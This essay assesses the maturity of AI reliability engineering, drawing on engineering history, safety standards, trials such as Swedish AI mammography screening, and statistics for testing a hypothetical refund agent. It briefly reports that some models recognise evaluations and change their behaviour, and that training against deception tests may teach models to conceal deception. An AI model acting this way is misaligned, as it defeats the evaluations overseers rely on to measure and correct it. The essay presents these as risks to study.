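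An engineering discipline can take a long time to mature. Gibbs (1994), in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, describes Shaw's comparison of software engineering with chemical engineering. In 1775 the French Academy offered a reward for a way to turn brine into alkali. It was 1915 before Arthur D. Little refined the idea of unit operations, standard steps such as distillation that an engineer can combine to build a new plant.

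Shaw's later slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describe a similar history for bridges. The Romans learned from collapses and repairs. Good theories of force and strength existed by about 1700, and tables of the properties of materials by 1750, but engineers did not formally analyse a whole bridge until about 1850. Having a theory was not enough to prevent an iron bridge over the River Dee from failing in 1847. Shaw writes that engineering enables "ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". For example, Pennsylvania's transport department now requires engineers to design simple bridges with its software, which produces designs for spans of 18 to 200 feet.

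Shaw's account and the history of boilers suggest five things to look for:

- Agreed definitions: two engineers who watch the same system count the same events as failures.
- Predictive theory: engineers can calculate from a design roughly how the product will behave.
- Standard methods with known error: a test result comes with a justified margin.
- Shared failure data: engineers learn from failures in other companies, and know how much use produced them.
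- Qualified practitioners: someone checks that the people responsible are competent.

The boiler example comes from Leveson's essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in the IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Between 1816 and 1848, 233 explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people. Engineers had added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators had financial reasons to override the devices.

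Congress passed a law in 1852 that reduced steamboat accidents, but it did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which kept exploding. Britain enforced high standards later in the century, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there, compared with 383 in the United States. Leveson does not say how many boilers each country had, but the United States had only about twice as many people, so the number of boilers is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference in deaths.

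The steamboat law came before engineers fully understood how boilers generate steam, so inspection and enforced standards can prevent accidents while the theory is still incomplete. That is encouraging for AI, where nobody knows how long a theory will take to develop.

### The case that AI reliability is immature

The National Academies make the most systematic case that the discipline is immature. They conclude in Finding 4-1 that putting machine learning safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" combining machine learning with systems engineering. They note that most evaluation concerns the model alone. They found little in research, standards or established practice on how to evaluate a whole system once the model is integrated and in use, an area they call "largely a green field". They also consider the ability to recover from unexpected conditions largely unaddressed.

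George Pappas, who chaired the study, says in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while a safety-critical system should have an error rate of one in a billion. A 3% error rate is 30 million times higher than that, but the two rates measure different things. The 3% is the share of individual outputs that a model gets wrong, while aviation's one in a billion is a limit per flight hour, which engineers meet by combining less reliable parts. A car can likewise combine many observations of the same pedestrian from several kinds of sensor. Engineers often don't know how independent the errors in those observations would be, so the true gap in reliability is also unknown.

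Pappas also describes a difference in habits that is harder to dismiss. Safety engineers let a system operate only where they can show it is safe, while machine learning researchers try to make one model work everywhere. The refund agent comes from the second tradition, so the shop has to add restrictions itself.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the policy research group New Lines Institute, argues that companies skipped a stage of development. It draws on the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who uses the US Defense Department's nine levels of technological readiness. Levels 1 to 3 cover research, 4 to 6 cover tests in increasingly realistic surroundings, and 7 to 9 cover use in a complete system. In Cummings's view, generative AI went almost directly from research to customers, with none of the sustained development that military drones had for 30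 years.

As a result, according to Carchidi, organisations that use these models have had to rearrange their work around limits that nobody understands well. This is true of the shop, which has to provide the payment cap, the checkers, the staged frauds and the staff who handle doubtful cases. Another shop that bought the same model would have to do most of that work again.

However, Carchidi's standard is too strict in one respect. Carchidi faults complex models because their performance can't be guaranteed, and requires the same input to produce the same output. Mature industries don't offer such guarantees either. Aircraft engines sometimes fail in flight, but airlines can still use them because engineers know how often they fail and design the aircraft to survive it. A model whose output varies from run to run is also acceptable if engineers know how often it fails and design the rest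 of the system to tolerate those failures. Carchidi wants the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Such systems might be easier to verify, but someone would still have to measure how often the learned part fails.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, says that "Machine learning is not a mature industry." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in December 2025 as the author's own opinion. Refinery engineers usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed models of what causes what, whereas the leading AI companies, according to the essay, have benchmarks.

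A refinery's engineers also tell managers how large a risk would be if nobody did anything, what they propose to do, and how much risk would remain. The author puts the highest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death. As far as the author knew, no major AI company had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Anthropic's "very low but not fully negligible" comes close, but it includes no number to compare with 1 in 10,000.

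The author believes that superintelligent AI would very probably destroy humanity and wants an international ban on building it. Readers can reject that forecast and still accept the point about records. The essay also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as an emergency valve that has stuck open. Training a model to pass a test for deception may teach it to conceal deception instead of avoiding it, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

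More than a hundred experts prepared the 2026 International AI Safety Report, with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, the experts found that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) adds that some models can distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour. Unless engineers know how far an evaluation's results differ from real use, they can't correct for the difference as they would for an instrument that reads 10% too low.

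### The case against

Some AI systems already have evidence that would satisfy a demanding engineer. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every set of images. In the AI group, software scored each set for risk, then one radiologist read most sets and two read those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results.

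Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Some cancers are diagnosed between two screenings, often because the earlier screening missed a tumour. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so a large increase is unlikely, but the trial does not show that AI reduces these cancers.

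The trial meets several of the criteria. A missed cancer is a clear failure, and a later diagnosis can reveal it whether or not the software was confident. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, so the test closely matched real use. Random assignment made the two groups comparable. AI-supported screening still missed about one cancer in five, a far higher failure rate than one in a billion, but it was at least as good as the existing method. So a discipline can measure a system well even when the system fails often.

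The result covers one product used alongside radiologists in Sweden. Hospitals would need more evidence to use a new version of the software, switch to a different make of X-ray machine or remove the radiologists. A new drug would also need more evidence at a different dose, and few people would call drug trials immature for that reason.

Waymo's crash record is a second example, since outside researchers have checked it with their own benchmark. Much of the statistics behind such comparisons is also decades old and applies equally to neural networks and pumps. The shop's main doubts are about its judge and its thieves rather than the statistics.

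Critics can also overstate the lack of theory. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that a language model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as developers add data, computing power and adjustable values. Developers have used such curves to plan their models. But a lower average error doesn't show how often a shop's agent will pay a thief. The shop would need a theory of how deep learning models generalise to new cases, and Carchidi cites a review by Grote, Genin and Sullivan that finds no established one.

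It also matters where companies use the technology. Carchidi acknowledges that they have mostly put language models into work where failures do limited damage. If each failure costs 50 dollars, a company can afford to learn by failure and repair, as the Romans did with bridges. But it can only learn from failures it notices, and some, such as a successful fraud, are harder to notice than a collapsed bridge.

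### Does ordinary software do any better?

Defenders of AI can reply that software engineering never matured either. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish that any software meets aviation's strictest reliability targets. According to InfoQ's *Software* (2015), Shaw still thought that software developers were not consistently practising engineering.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) makes several complaints about software that people now make about AI. Individual companies could predict how many defects their products would have, but hardly anyone collected defect data across the industry. No American agency had the job of investigating software failures or even recording the deaths they caused. Many people also considered passing tests sufficient evidence that software was dependable.

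Buyers also asked for impossible reliability figures. The Federal Aviation Administration once specified that a new air traffic control system could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year. Collecting the data to check this would have taken ten years. The agency later raised the limit to five minutes, and eventually cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

Buyers could not rely on a good development process either. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. It also pointed out that a few tests reveal much more about a physical object than about a program. If a beam holds 10 tonnes, it will also hold 9, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one.

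AI and conventional software are both hard to test to the strictest limits, but they differ in what else engineers can do to check them. Leveson's essay describes the computer that shuts down a Canadian nuclear plant in an emergency. Its program had about 6,000 lines, written in the simplest possible style, and engineers could check it with formal and informal methods as well as testing. They also added hardware that would act if the software stopped responding. The equivalent system for Sizewell B had 100,000 lines, which Leveson considered too many for the most sophisticated verification techniques.

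Engineers can't review or simplify a large language model in this way, because training does not produce readable rules. If a conventional program pays the wrong amount, a programmer can usually find and correct the instruction responsible. Developers can respond to the same error in a model by changing the prompt or retraining the model, but then they have to find out what else has changed.

Some software teams also learned to predict their own failures. According to Gibbs, the team that wrote the space shuttle's onboard software could reliably predict how many bugs each new version would contain. It did this without a general theory of programming errors, by keeping careful records and repairing the flaw in testing that had let each bug through. The shop could try this too, but some of its old records would become less useful every time its vendor replaced the model.

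The comparison therefore rebuts the claim that AI is uniquely untestable, but it does not show that AI is as trustworthy as the best conventional software, whose developers could read its code and had a history of similar versions.

### What do the standards require?

The shop's manager could look for a limit or a method in several official documents. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is an international specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of driverless vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI in functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. That year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also issued guidance on planned changes to AI in medical devices, and the EU adopted its AI Act, whose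 Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness.

| Document | What it asks of developers | Limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | None; developers derive their own |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | Set acceptance criteria for the vehicle and show that it meets them | Suggested: one death in 10 million hours |
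| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing binding; it describes risks and methods | None |
| EASA concept paper | Follow a documented process for data, training and verification | None for the model; the aircraft's limits still apply |
| FDA guidance | Describe future changes in advance and how to test them | None; the FDA assesses each product |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems, and declare the accuracy | None |

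Most of these documents regulate the process. Where numbers exist, they apply to the whole vehicle or aircraft, and the developer has to work out what they imply for the learned component. Such numbers can also be hard to check. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the suggested limit for driverless vehicles of one death per 10 million hours is one per 250 million miles, less than half the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A manufacturer would need about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this limit.

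Regulators can set more practical numbers for a single narrow product. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system…* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested software that diagnoses eye disease in people with diabetes. Before the trial, the researchers set minimum targets of detecting 85% of patients with the disease and clearing 82.5% of those without it. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. The same approach would be much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody could list all its tasks, let alone set a target for each.

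ISO/IEC TR 5469 accounts for this difficulty by dividing AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. A language model would probably fall into Class III if the shop relied on it alone to prevent harm, while the payment cap would not need the AI classification. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which would contain requirements, unlike TR 5469.

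The AI Act's accuracy requirements would probably not help a shop that uses AI to answer refund requests, because they apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs or credit. Even developers of high-risk systems have to decide what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is until there are agreed benchmarks.

Jonathan How of MIT, another member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh that guidance has made a lot of progress but remains inadequate. More detailed rules would not necessarily be better. Jackson reports that Microsoft spent more on a security certificate for its operating systems than on its own protective measures, though it believed the certificate did far less good. Leveson warns that manufacturers may feel no duty to go beyond a standard, and that a poor standard can increase risk. A strict number would not help much if nobody could check it, as with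 the three seconds a year. Guidance therefore lacks numbers partly because the methods for checking them are missing.

### A judgement for each kind of system

The word "immature" covers too much, because different kinds of AI system meet different criteria:

| Criterion | Narrow medical classifier | Driverless car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of failure | Yes, if later events reveal the right answer | Yes for crashes, less so for blocking a road | Each company writes its own |
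| Predictive theory | No | Only for some parts | No |
| Methods with known error | Yes, including randomised trials | Yes for common crashes, after millions of miles | For common failures, if the tests resemble real use |
| Shared failure data | Published trials, but less on later use | Crash reports, with mileage from some companies | Incidents, but hardly any figures on use |
| Qualified practitioners | Doctors have licences, the software's developers don't | No special licence for the developers | No recognised qualification |

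Every entry in the last row is weak. Leveson noted that many American government standards require a licensed engineer on critical projects, but that no similar requirement applied to the people who wrote the software. An American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019 because so few people took it.

The design of narrow classifiers can fairly be called immature, because engineers can't calculate how well a system will work before testing it. Evaluation is more mature, since researchers can measure performance with methods that medicine has used for decades. Even so, many products reach hospitals without a trial as large as the Swedish one.

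Driverless cars are at an intermediate stage. Engineers can measure their crash rates after extensive use and compare them with human drivers' rates, but can't yet establish the death rate or rule out an unusual event that affects a whole fleet. Carchidi mentions a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights went dark, some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street, and the company suspended its service for the day. Boiler engineers were in a similar position when they had inspections and accident records but no full theory.

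General-purpose agents are still close to Shaw's craft stage. A talented team can build a refund agent that works well, but another team has no handbook for repeating that success, and neither team can predict how often its agent will approve a fraudulent refund. A shop can accept that uncertainty if it limits each loss and keeps people involved, but a hospital could not accept it in a similar agent that prescribes medicine on its own.

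## Which methods would have to be developed?

A handbook for refund agents would need failure rates that one company measured and another could use. Pan and colleagues think researchers need ways to collect such data more than they need another classification of failures. Some of the missing methods depend on others. Nobody can compare laboratory scores with failure rates in use until companies record those rates, and they can't pool their records until they agree on what makes a failure severe.

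### A record of each failure and the use behind it

Pan and colleagues would link every failure to the agent's task, configuration and exposure, to whatever the agent read, did and changed, and to the eventual repair. For the refund agent, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Refund of 84 dollars for a parcel that turned out to be empty |
| How found | The warehouse opened the parcel five days later; it opens one in four |
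| Configuration | No. 41: model of 2 September, prompt 17, refund policy of 1 October, payment tool 3.2 |
| Exposure | 212,000 requests under no. 41 so far, 9,300 of them about returned goods |
| Earlier failures of this kind | Two under no. 41 |
| Information read | Order record, courier's scan |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, courier lookup, payment |
| Memory | Nothing read or stored |
| Permissions | Payment below the 100-dollar cap, so no approval needed |
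| Human involvement | None before the payment |
| Severity | Class 2: money lost, under 100 dollars |
| Repair | From no. 42, payment waits until the warehouse has opened the parcel |

The three known failures amount to 1 in 3,100 returns. The warehouse opens only a quarter of the parcels, so if it picks them at random, the true rate is probably nearer 1 in 775. Another shop could apply that rate to its own share of returns, but it couldn't do that with only a report of three empty boxes. To fill in the exposure line, the shop has to log every request, including the ones that went well.

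Current software covers only part of this. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compares five platforms that companies use to run and monitor agents. All five track prompt versions and record what the agent does, but none keeps a fixed record of the whole configuration or of which parts depend on which. Quessadda-Vial's prototype adds both and works with three common agent frameworks.

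The shop has to set this up before anything goes wrong. In an abstract that the US standards institute NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that investigations fail unless someone has already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce a run. Missing details also weaken the statistics. Suppose an assessor knows that a system failed twice, but not which of two kinds each failure was. Salako and Muhammad show that a cautious assessor has to consider all three possible splits and adopt the one that gives the least confidence.

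A record format would pass a fair test if two teams, working separately from the same month of logs, calculated the same failure rates.

### A shared scale of severity

The shop invented "class 2" itself, so another company's class 2 could mean something else. In aviation, each class has defined effects and a permitted rate. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by the researchers behind the twelve reliability metrics, calls for something similar for agents. The guidance would set reliability requirements for each setting, such as healthcare or customer service, just as safety integrity levels reflect the consequences of a failure.

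A scale for agents would have to rank very different kinds of harm, such as a loss of 84 dollars, a disclosed address, and a refund wrongly denied to someone who needed the money. The closest existing measure is the Princeton study's harm score, which depends on grading by a language model.

To test a scale, researchers could have assessors from different companies grade the same events. They would need to measure agreement on serious events separately, because high overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about them. If two assessors each call 10% of events serious and agree on 90% of all events, then when one calls an event serious, the other agrees only half the time. The scale would have to produce much higher agreement than that on serious events.

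### Real requests without real customers' secrets

Customers' requests contain names, addresses and complaints, so the shop can't publish them as they are. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark avoids this privacy problem because the company's own analysts wrote the questions, but such a benchmark can't show what mix of questions users ask.

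Another possibility is to bring the models to the data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a closed environment in which NIST tests volunteers' models on data the developers have not seen. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. An agent would be harder to test this way because it would also need working copies of the shop's databases and payment tools.

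Shops could also share counts instead of requests. Differential privacy adds random noise to a count, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular customer contributed to it. At a fairly strict setting, the noise is typically about 14. That hardly alters a count of 300,000 requests, but it drowns a count of 3 harmful actions. If a hundred such shops let a trusted body add up their counts before it applied the noise, the total would be about 300 harmful actions and the noise about 5% of that. (This assumes one request per customer; more would need more noise.)

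Researchers could test such a scheme on invented requests with a known failure rate. It would work if outsiders could recover that rate and determined attackers could not identify the customers.

### How much does evidence about the old version count?

Suppose the refund agent has just passed 300,000 test requests without a harmful action when the vendor replaces the model. The test result applies to a system the shop no longer runs. The shop could repeat the whole test, but each run costs $30,000 plus grading, so if the model changed monthly, the shop would spend more than $360,000 a year.

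Engineers often don't have to retest all of a conventional program after changing it. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* calculates a program's reliability from its execution paths, so engineers only need to remeasure the paths that run through a changed component. In an AI system, a new payment tool might affect only the requests that lead to a payment, but a change to the model or the prompt can affect every request, because every request passes through both. Quessadda-Vial's method traces which parts depend on a change, but it doesn't show how much their behaviour will differ.

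A better model can still fail where the old one succeeded. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming tasks, every new model failed at least 8% of the tasks that its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, predicted these losses across all tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which produced a clear net gain in only one of three examples. Even if a new model is more reliable overall, engineers can't assume that a request is still safe just because the old version handled it well.

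#### Regression tests

A regression test reruns old cases to check whether a change has broken anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software (2026)* proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Good records make such tests easier to build. *Chronicle (2026)* turns a recorded failure into a test by running new code at chosen points and supplying the recorded replies everywhere else. A full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times.

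One failed test is weak evidence about a language model, because its outputs vary. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) therefore group similar test cases. After a change, they run a few cases from each group and use the agent's logs to rank the groups by their estimated likelihood of having got worse. This ranking beat a random order on every data set they tried, all of which involved software repair.

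Regression tests are good at detecting frequent failures on one kind of input, but they usually miss a small increase in rare harms across all inputs. If an update made the agent pay on one in ten forged letters, a test with 50 forged letters would reveal the problem 99% of the time. If an update doubled the overall rate of harm to 2 in 100,000, a test with 1,000 typical requests would reveal it only 2% of the time.

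Reusing old results to save effort can also distort an estimate. She and Lin analysed 574 runs of their agent's 519-question benchmark over 52 days of changes. One method reran about 69% of the questions and reused old results for those whose outcomes had been stable, and its estimate of the pass rate was off by 1.54 percentage points on average. Running a random 67% of the questions, without reusing any results, gave an estimate that was off by only 0.93 points. The best method chose each question based on the answers so far, and was off by 1.03 points after just 200 questions. That accuracy is useful for comparing versions, but an error of one percentage point is a thousand times the shop's limit.

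#### Discounting the old results

Statisticians have a standard way to count old data partially, called the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that 0 ignores the old data and 1 counts them in full. After two clean tests, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is roughly

3 / (*a* × old requests + new requests)

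If the shop sets *a* to 0.5, its 300,000 old requests count as 150,000 new ones, and it needs about 150,000 more. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss (2026)* finds that when the old record is very long, the best *a* shrinks as the record grows. The old data therefore never count for more than a fixed number of new tests, and that number is lower the more the two versions differ. Even 30 million old requests may not be enough for a shop to skip testing.

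The difficulty is choosing *a*. One variant adjusts *a* according to how well the old and new results agree. But if neither test finds a harmful action, the results always appear to agree, even if the new version is considerably worse. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests using an old model's results as a starting point for ranking its successor, but tests this only on simulated models that behave like biased coins.

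Conservative Bayesian inference asks the shop for a different number, its confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. As before, *θ* is the prior confidence in a strict goal *ε*, here for the old version, and *p* is the limit. After *n*₁ clean tests of the old version and *n*₂ of the new one, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives a confidence of at least *G* / (*G* + *B*), where

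*G* = (*φ* + *θ* − 1) × (1 − *ε*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*B* = (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₂) + (1 − *φ*) × (1 − *p*)^*n*₂

(This leaves out a negligible term for the lowest credible failure rate.) *G* covers the case where both versions meet the goal. The first part of *B* covers the case where both are just over the limit, which clean tests of either version make less plausible. The second part covers the case where the old version was nearly perfect and only the new one is over the limit. Tests of the old version can't rule that out, so only *n*₂ appears in this part.

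The table applies each approach to the refund agent after 300,000 clean requests on the old version. The last four rows use a goal of 1 in 10 million and a *θ* of 90%.

| Approach | New clean requests needed | Chance that a new version at twice the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | 299,600 | 0.25% |
| Old requests count half | 149,600 | 5% |
| 99% sure the new version is no worse | 0 | 100% |
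| 95% sure | 23,900 | 62% |
| 90% sure | 95,300 | 15% |
| 80% sure | 176,400 | 3% |

A change of a few percentage points in *φ* can change the required test from none to 95,300 requests. Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity for driverless cars. After the old version had driven 69 million clean miles, the new one needed no further miles if the assessor was certain it was no worse. It needed 19 million if the assessor was 99% confident, and 170 million at 80%.

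More old evidence can make the task harder. With 3 million old requests instead of 300,000, the shop at 90% confidence would need 117,700 new requests instead of 95,300. A very long record without failures makes it more plausible that the old version was nearly perfect, so a wider range of failure rates would make the new version worse than the old one.

The shop could base *φ* on earlier updates. If 18 of the last 20 were no worse, 90% would be a natural choice. But the shop can establish that an update was no worse only for common mistakes, since comparing rates of harm near 1 in 100,000 would take millions of requests per update. The saving can also be modest. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 clean winter driving scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, although the car stayed the same and the assessor was 90% sure that summer was no more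 dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

To test any of these methods, researchers could apply it to past updates and check how often the new version's true rate exceeded the calculated bound. The bound would have to hold for 59 updates in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 5% of updates. She and Lin used a similar design, fitting their methods to the first 287 runs and testing them on the next 287, but they predicted benchmark scores rather than failure rates.

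Some agents also change without a new release, because they store notes or adjust themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat each retained change as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after.

### Do laboratory scores predict failures in use?

Most controlled studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed. Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm the results before anyone estimates failure rates from them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

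A validation study would test several agents, publish a predicted failure rate for each and then record how often each failed in use. It would need about 29 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual failure rates. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the predictions were accurate, because every agent could fail ten times as often in use as in the laboratory and still be ranked correctly. The results would be convincing if the predicted ranges contained the actual failure rate for about 95% of new agents.

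Companies would complicate such a study by releasing only the agents that did well in the laboratory, which narrows the range of scores and hides part of the relationship. Harmful actions would also be too rare for the first studies to predict, at about three a month for an agent exactly at the shop's limit. Those studies would have to predict common failures instead, such as decisions that staff overrule, and later ones would have to check whether harmful actions follow the same pattern.

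### Where the research agendas disagree

The National Academies list ten research gaps. Two concern data: better tools for specifying and collecting it, and benchmark data sets for safety-critical uses. Five concern the learned component: learning methods that cope with a changing mix of scenarios, protection against accidental correlations, explanations of outputs, ways to represent uncertainty about complex predictions, and ways to calibrate it. The remaining three are verification that works on larger networks, evaluation of whole systems throughout their life, and metrics and guardrails for particular tasks. The list does not include a shared record of failures and exposure, which Pan and colleagues consider essential, perhaps partly because the National Academies concentrate on physical systems such as cars, which already have crash reports and mileage.

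The Princeton researchers would start with standard test protocols and better benchmarks, because they found that benchmark errors distort reliability scores. They also want incident reports like those in aviation's anonymous reporting system. Such reports would reveal the causes of failures but not the failure rates that Pan and colleagues want.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, prioritises flexibility. An organisation sets its objectives, builds an evaluation for its own setting, takes the measurements and examines the evidence. This would help the shop plan its tests, but two shops could follow the framework and still produce figures that can't be compared.

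DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a more ambitious programme called AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. If it succeeded, engineers could predict some failures instead of counting them, and would depend less on evidence from old versions of a system. The National Academies credit an earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, with helping to advance verification.

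Some engineers would prioritise designing systems to tolerate failures over developing these methods. The Princeton researchers call rollback and undo especially critical where no person checks an agent's actions. Pan and colleagues emphasise measurement, but they would still restrict irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in use. The National Academies are more cautious, saying that extra safeguards may not fully compensate for a model that degrades or fails to recognise its inputs.

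Tolerant design reduces the testing needed wherever a harm is reversible. Suppose the shop holds each refund for two days and stops at least 80% of wrongful payments in that time. The agent may then propose five wrongful payments in 100,000 requests instead of one. The shop could support both figures, with 95% confidence overall, by running about 74,000 requests with no wrongful proposal, a quarter of the original test, and stopping 17 out of 17 staged wrongful payments. The staged payments have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A delay can't take back a customer's address once the agent has disclosed it. For that harm, the shop needs either software that keeps addresses out of the agent's reach or a test of the full 300,000 requests.
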